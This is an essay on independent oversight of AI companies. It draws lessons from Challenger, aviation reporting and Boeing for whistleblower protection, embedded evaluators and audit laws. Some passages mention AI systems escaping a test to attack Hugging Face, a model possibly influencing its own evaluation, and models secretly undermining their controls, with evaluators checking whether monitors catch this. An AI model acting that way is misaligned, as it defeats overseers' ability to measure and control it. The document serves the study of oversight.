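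Weak tests make that protection harder to defend. If the test in the example found a fatal fault only 40% of the time instead of 80%, its total value to everyone would fall from 16 million dollars to 8 million, less than the 10 million it costs. A manager could then justifiably cancel it. But if the possible loss were 10 billion dollars instead of one billion, even the weak test would be worth 80 million. People who fear an AI catastrophe therefore have good reason to pay for imperfect tests and for research into better ones.

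*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, compares the pressure on AI companies with the pressure on NASA before Challenger. Its best example is a disclosure in Anthropic's own documentation that staff, short of time, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its abilities were measured. According to the post, nobody independently verified the affected software. The IEEE standard would have asked the checkers to test a tool they shared with the developers, and here that tool was the model being evaluated. The post is less convincing as history, because it presents Apollo as an example of careful, independent checks but discusses the fatal 1967 fire mainly to praise NASA's response.

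Byrnes doubts that anyone can yet apply aerospace methods to AGI, but he is equally worried about the companies, which he thinks lack the ability, the culture and the time for rigorous engineering, and generally even the desire. His doubts about the methods are therefore not a reason to let companies judge their own tests without oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

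An independent authority would still need evidence to base its decisions on. When that evidence is weak, it matters more who bears the burden of proof, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch. If developers had to prove that an advanced model was as safe as an airliner, they probably could not release one. Some people want development to wait until such proof is possible, while others want to delay regulation because the science of AI safety is immature.

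An authority could ask for less than that and still refuse a launch when the developer cannot explain a serious warning. NASA did this with Starliner's return, when it had another spacecraft available. AI developers usually have a fallback too, since they can keep selling the previous model while they investigate.

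## Whistleblower channels, 1976 to 2026

A technical authority can act only on warnings that reach it. The engineers' objections to launching Challenger, for example, never reached the head of the Shuttle programme. Governments and companies have tried three kinds of channel for warnings. Confidential incident reporting keeps the sender's name secret. Laws against retaliation let people report openly and compensate them if their employer punishes them. Internal hotlines take the report to somebody else inside the company, such as its lawyers or directors.

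### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

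The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. Its analysts read each report, call the sender if they need more detail, and then return the part of the form with the sender's name on it. They put an anonymous version in a public database and alert the FAA to urgent hazards.

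Pilots also get limited immunity. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence, although it may still record the violation. Crimes, accidents and deliberate breaches do not qualify, nor do pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. By waiving some punishments, the FAA learns of mistakes it would never have detected. This works well for honest errors, but a manager who knowingly cancels a required test would get no immunity for reporting it.

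NASA has collected more than two million reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, but it cannot make anyone act on them. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, several pilots used the system to complain about the aircraft, and one captain called its flight manual badly inadequate. The MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

Anonymity is also easier to protect in a large industry. Thousands of pilots fly into the same airports, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of a test at one of them could identify the company and perhaps the team.

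### Protection for people who use their names

In April 2000, Congress passed a law, usually known as AIR21, that bars airlines and their contractors from punishing employees for telling the employer or the federal government about a suspected breach of air safety rules. A punished employee has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department and has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The department can order the employer to restore the employee's job and lost pay.

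This division of the burden of proof is the most valuable part of the law. If the employee had to prove the motive, most employers would win whether or not they had retaliated, because an employee can rarely prove what a manager was thinking and an employer can usually find some fault in the employee's record.

AIR21's whistleblower protection named airlines and the companies that worked for them, so it was debatable whether it covered the people who design and build aircraft. In December 2020, after the MAX crashes, Congress expressly extended the protection to manufacturers and their suppliers.

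Internal hotlines spread after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting concerns to a committee of the board. Many companies accept safety complaints through the same system. Within hours, an internal report can reach an engineer who understands the problem, and it gives away no trade secrets. But the company decides whether to act on the report, and an anonymous employee may never find out what it decided.

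### Boisjoly and McDonald after Challenger

In July 1985, six months before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in a memo that the O-ring problem could kill people. After the accident he gave his memos to the Rogers Commission and testified about the teleconference. He later said that managers had cut him off from NASA and from the redesign of the joint. Neighbours in his Utah town, which depended on Thiokol, shunned him. He went on sick leave in the summer of 1986 and never returned to the company. He sued it, and a federal judge dismissed his claims in 1988.

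Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, fared better. He had refused to sign the launch recommendation, and after he told the Commission that the engineers had objected, Thiokol took away much of his job. The Commission's chairman then publicly rebuked the company, members of Congress threatened its contracts, and Thiokol put McDonald in charge of the redesign. He was lucky to be testifying to a presidential commission that had national attention.

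A law like AIR21 might have saved Boisjoly's career, but his warning would still not have gone beyond Marshall that night. The law might not even have protected him if he had called the head of the Shuttle programme, because no law forbade launching with cold O-rings.

### Employees at Boeing

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged him to stop the production line. Boeing kept it running. The first MAX crashed four months later. Investigators traced both MAX crashes mainly to the design of the MCAS software, so a pause in production would probably not have prevented them. Pierson was still right to worry about the factory, as the missing door bolts later showed.

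Curtis Ewbank, the engineer who had wanted a computed airspeed display on the MAX, used Boeing's internal complaint system in 2019, after the second crash. He wrote that his fear of retaliation was high despite the company's assurances. Boeing already had a hotline when its managers rejected his proposal, but employees have little reason to report a rejected design proposal until events show how important it was.

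John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, filed an AIR21 complaint with the Labor Department in January 2017, alleging that Boeing had punished him for reporting defects in the 787. Boeing denied punishing him. The case was still undecided seven years later, when he died by suicide in March 2024, partway through giving evidence. An engineer deciding whether to speak up will consider how long such a case takes as well as the legal protections.

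Boeing employees became much more willing to report problems to the FAA after the door plug blew out in January 2024. The agency received 11 whistleblower reports about the company in 2023 and 126 in the first five months of 2024, about 27 times as many per month. Conditions in Boeing's factories surely did not worsen that much, so many of these employees had probably known about problems for some time and told only each other or their managers.

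### Lochridge and the Titan submersible

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, which had an experimental carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, inspected Titan and reported that nobody had scanned the hull properly for flaws. He also found that the manufacturer had certified the viewport for only about a third of the Titanic's depth. OceanGate dismissed him within days of his report.

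Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation cases for the Labor Department, under a law that protects seamen who report breaches of maritime safety rules. OceanGate sued him, and he countersued. He later testified that after eight months an official told him OSHA had not begun to investigate and had 11 cases ahead of his. Two months later he gave up, and both sides dropped their lawsuits. Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

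The US Coast Guard's August 2025 report mainly blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of Titan, but it also listed an ineffective whistleblower process as a contributing factor. The investigators thought the government had missed an early chance to intervene because OSHA handled the complaint slowly and coordinated poorly with the Coast Guard.

OSHA had to decide whether OceanGate had unlawfully punished Lochridge, which can reasonably take months. Engineers needed to inspect the hull immediately, whatever OSHA decided. A retaliation law works as a safety channel only if the agency that receives the complaint passes the technical warning directly to someone who can test it and stop operations.

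### What researchers have measured

Companies rarely publish what their employees report, so the best data concern fraud and lawsuits rather than unsafe designs. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such companies, 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties.

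Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

Safety warnings are harder to reward than reports of fraud, because the government can pay for a fraud report out of the money it recovers, while preventing an accident recovers no money. In the earlier worked example, running the skipped test would leave everyone together $6 million better off. Suppose an engineer's report has a one in four chance of getting the test reinstated, which makes the report worth $1.5 million on average, and a 40% chance of costing the engineer $1 million in lost earnings. The engineer's expected loss is $400,000, and a law that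 recovers half the lost earnings would still leave an expected loss of $200,000.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales could study only exposed frauds, and the proportions might be quite different among hidden ones. Accounting fraud is also illegal, while an unwise launch may not be.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting scholars Stubben and Welch, used records from a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A typical difference in use (one standard deviation) went with roughly 7% fewer lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs. Directors are therefore probably wrong to treat a lack of hotline reports as a good sign.

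However, these are correlations among the customers of one supplier. Managers who listen to complaints may also run a company well in other ways that keep it out of court. An outsider who sees only the number of reports also cannot tell which company is safer. Twenty reports could mean 40 problems at a company where people report half of what they see, or 200 at one where they report a tenth.

### Dangers that no law forbids

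AI companies have been able to keep former employees quiet by putting their shares at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Staff also lacked a safe way to reach the board. The Washington Post reported that the investigation into chief executive Sam Altman's conduct, which ended in March 2024, had given employees no confidential way to share what they knew, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

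That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

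The letter's main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks its signatories feared were not yet illegal. Legislators write safety rules after they understand a danger, often after it has killed people. The employees who build a new technology may understand the danger years earlier, when they have no violation to report.

Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face attack as an example. If an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that the agents could escape from the test and had told a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. The general federal whistleblower law covers only government staff. Protections for private employees cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

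One alternative is to protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, a standard that federal employees have had for decades. This would protect mistaken alarms as well as correct ones, and some employers will object to that. But an engineer who has to be certain before speaking is in the same position as Boisjoly on the teleconference. Because the danger must be specific, a general fear that AI will destroy humanity would probably not qualify, whereas a report that agents in a named test can reach the internet probably would.

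### The rules in California, Europe and Washington

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, offers partial protection. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported, which addresses a common weakness of hotlines. As under AIR21, the employer must prove that it would have taken the same action against the employee without the report.

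The law protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific danger of catastrophe. The second ground is narrow because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted the Hugging Face attack, and nothing worse, might have had to rely on the first ground.

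In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel for anonymously reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act to its AI Office. EU protection against retaliation was due to cover such reports from 2 August 2026. Like most American protection, it applies to reports of breaches of law, but this limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignores a danger may therefore be breaking the law even if no rule mentions that danger.

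The United States has no federal equivalent. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), proposed by three Republican and three Democratic senators led by Chuck Grassley, would protect AI employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep retaliation cases out of court. Grassley's office counted 22 groups supporting the bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill offers no reward, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so the engineer in the worked example would still face an expected loss.

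Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Legal 500 described that bill as still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing for additions to the defence bill at the end of that month. If this Congress does not pass the legislation by early January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the Democratic majorities elected in November.

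### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety leadership and gave their accounts of what happened.

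Korbak wrote that managers told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job. He had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believed this was the real reason, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denied it, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

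OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported her reply that she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. These were to keep the promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor models, and to let staff talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere.

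On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" without explaining further, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It had not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether anyone was harmed, and it had not published the findings of its investigation. METR, which might know whether it had received anything confidential, declined to comment.

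The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Wang agrees that she still had access to the inbox, and Korbak and Balesni agree that their contact with outsiders came up when OpenAI dismissed them. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. Or they may have done something serious that OpenAI cannot describe without exposing private or legally sensitive information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely sided with the researchers on his blog, thezvi, accepted that a company with good reasons might be unable to share them.

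Korbak had recently written in public that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which is some evidence against a simple purge of critics. But the company's past makes outsiders less willing to trust it. In April 2024 it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. This history is a reason to want evidence from OpenAI, but it doesn't show what happened this time.

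SB 53 might protect warnings that the three gave to managers about catastrophic risks. It would give less protection to conversations with METR, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling what information gets out, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, and the investigators could learn only what OpenAI's staff were willing to tell them.

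Employees who do not know why their colleagues lost their jobs will be cautious with outside evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is true. The letter therefore asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. With written rules, the next technical contact would know what is safe to share, and OpenAI could cite the specific rule if that person broke one.

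## Outside assessors and required audits for AI, 2025 to 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development and promised, as a first step, to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Such embedded assessors work for an outside organisation but have access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* in The Indian Express, Amodei wanted them to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence".

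The companies then had to turn these promises into contracts. By December, Anthropic had given one organisation something close to what Amodei described, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four organisations.

### What outside testers could not see

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. These tests usually took place shortly before launch, on a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as Kierans and colleagues did, that testing then is too late to catch harm during internal use. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alerts.

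The attack on Hugging Face supports both points. It happened during an internal test, and an outsider with a copy of the final model could not have discovered the June alert or the decision to let the test continue.

METR tried a fuller arrangement early in 2026. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies approved which confidential facts could appear in the public version, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, regardless of when companies released models. A review scheduled separately from launches is less likely to be cut short by a launch date, but it may come too late to affect a particular launch.

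### Anthropic's agreement with METR

OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted far more control than their leaders' promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would take trade secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch assessors work and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

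Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, and a week later it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

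METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. This right matters because readers cannot judge a redaction themselves without knowing what was removed.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

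| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It is at the first level, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing its opinion. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

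Anthropic compared METR's role to that of government examiners stationed permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). His objection is fair because the team must read a large company's internal records and design its own tests. Anthropic also chose METR, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

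About three weeks after its access began, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment added to worries that the leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. This is some evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic. That ability will face a harder test if METR wants to publish something that could delay a launch.

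### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Its plan gives each assessor a different task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describe:

| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
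| Apollo Research | Might models secretly undermine the controls on them, and would OpenAI notice? | Code, data, training records and intermediate versions, for agreed models and periods |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | What is going wrong inside a model during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce dangerous behaviour that its tests missed? | Samples of intermediate versions, tests and monitoring records from that run |
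| Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI systems | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

OpenAI and METR also intend to test OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled the scope of that work when OpenAI announced the agreements. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is more like a specialist contractor's service than an independent check.

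Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke this behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will supply the computing power and tools for the first stage.

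OpenAI can withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information would make the company look bad. It selects the employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

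Apollo's terms, reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also allow it to publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that managers ignored an alarm, for example, Apollo would need to find a record of the alarm or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

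The attestation rule exists because a single employee may be mistaken and an assessor should look for other evidence. But some of the most important facts about past failures came from conversations. For example, the engineers' objections on the teleconference before the Challenger launch became public through their testimony. Under an attestation rule, Thiokol and NASA could have declined to confirm those objections, and an investigator would have had trouble proving them any other way.

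Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training and the second on tests, internal use and monitoring. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. In a dispute, Apollo's main recourse is to explain publicly how a redaction weakens the evidence. This may work well when the company has a reputation to protect, but readers could still be left with a serious conclusion they cannot check.

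In principles published in September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before an assessor discloses them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software companies such time so that criminals do not learn of a flaw before the company repairs it. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or an AI company could release the model before the assessor discloses the problem.

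In 2027 Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results when it decides whether to release a model. This is the part of the programme closest to the old problem of overruled tests. An assessor who sees those decisions could find out whether a deadline affected them, which testing the model cannot reveal.

### Whether the access is employee-like

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Both criticisms appeared in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

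Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted assessors to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the article's tone calls for some caution, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

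OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside experts, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking important safety claims.

Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so the lack of standards is a weak excuse for such narrow access, though it explains why a first attempt might be clumsy. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen good partners without being forced to, but he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right, because an employee who could talk only to listed colleagues, and only about agreed models and dates, would find the job very hard.

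The agreed scope of an assessment could also leave out an important problem. The earlier METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI, for example, excluded the warnings that appeared during training in May. An assessor restricted to one training run cannot follow a suspicious message into another run.

Before it signed on to OpenAI's pilot, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, that embedded assessments might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a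 definite finding. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, but its article does not make clear how far this went beyond the limits announced in November.

If Apollo cannot tell whether a model is undermining its controls, the published terms do not require OpenAI to stop training or using that model. An inconclusive report would therefore leave the burden of proof on whoever argues for stopping, as at Thiokol, where engineers were asked to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe.

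### Who should pay the assessors

Public discussion of the agreements has focused much more on access than on funding. In October Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for the assessors' work and what business model could support it (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article). Most of the assessors are small non-profits, so a single large contract could make one dependent on the company it examines.

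Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, but this leaves other conflicts of interest. An assessor may hope for a job at the company, and assessors who know that a client might buy their firm have a reason to stay on good terms with it. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

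Auditors can have a financial conflict of interest. The usual example is Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. To avoid such a conflict in AI, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none stayed with one company too long. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

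Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to about $10 million to $50 million a year, which they compare to the audit fees of large listed companies. The sum is affordable and would grow with the industry. But capital spending is a poor measure for developers that rent their computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. A charge based on the computing power each developer uses would be harder to avoid.

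A company that disliked a voluntary fund's findings could also stop paying into it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Koivula and Tlaie would ask to start the fund, is an association of AI companies. A compulsory levy would be safer. Going by the Gujarat trial, central payment may also need to be combined with random assignment and other checks.

Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified assessors, and a company may have good reason to object to one, such as an assessor whose staff are about to join a rival. A third party could instead choose the assessor after letting the company reject candidates for stated security reasons. This would give the company's secrets some protection without letting the company pick a lenient assessor.

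The German inspection associations known as TÜV offer another model. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because the association also insured the boilers, it lost money when its inspectors missed a fault. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers could encourage AI assessments by charging assessed developers lower premiums, but they acknowledge that this is hard when one failure could cause losses around the world.

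The TÜV name does not protect inspectors from pressure by a client they depend on. In 2018 the mining company Vale hired TÜV SÜD, one of the successor organisations, to assess a dam at Brumadinho in Brazil. TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable, but it collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. AI companies that copied the TÜV model would need to copy both the early association's inspections and its shared responsibility for losses.

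### What the laws require

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill before passing it. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new model, summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The developer decides whether to hire evaluators, and it chooses and pays them. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework, but nobody has the power under the law to hold back a model.

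New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and made the law much like California's. The amended law still relies on the developer's own assessments and does not require an outside audit.

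Illinois's SB 315 is more direct and requires annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit works well for checking company-wide practices, such as whether the developer followed its framework and acted on alarms. It works less well for checking release decisions, because a developer may launch several models between audits. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the audits will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system.

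Two other California bills deal with the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. If the certifier refused or withdrew a certificate, the developer would not have that defence but could still release the system. Developers could choose among certifiers, so a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one unless the state policed them all.

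AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency before conducting audits under state law. It would also restrict their conflicts of interest and let the public report their misconduct. The bill does not require any developer to have an audit, so it would matter only if another law did. Registration also would not ensure that auditors were competent.

The European Union goes further in a code of practice published in July 2025, which describes one way for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if the company has searched properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company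 chooses the evaluators, and the code does not set up a central fund to pay them.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though European evaluators cannot stop a release themselves. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to examine a model on its behalf. These developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Unlike the American state laws, the Act lets a public authority both commission its own check and act on a bad result. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it means that a shortage weakens the rule.

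The FRONTIER bill is only a proposal, so the main US federal arrangement is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The company chooses the auditor, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord but, as Mowshowitz pointed out, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Signing a vague joint accord can thus make it easier for a company to retreat from a more specific pledge.

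### The case against compulsory audits

Assessors' wages are a small part of the cost of an audit. Apollo's pilot took six people four months, or two person-years, which would come to $1 million even at $500,000 a year per assessor. The company's own staff will also spend time collecting records and answering questions, and a late release could cost the most. Even a modest audit could be hard for a young company to afford, which is a good reason to limit any mandate to the largest developers.

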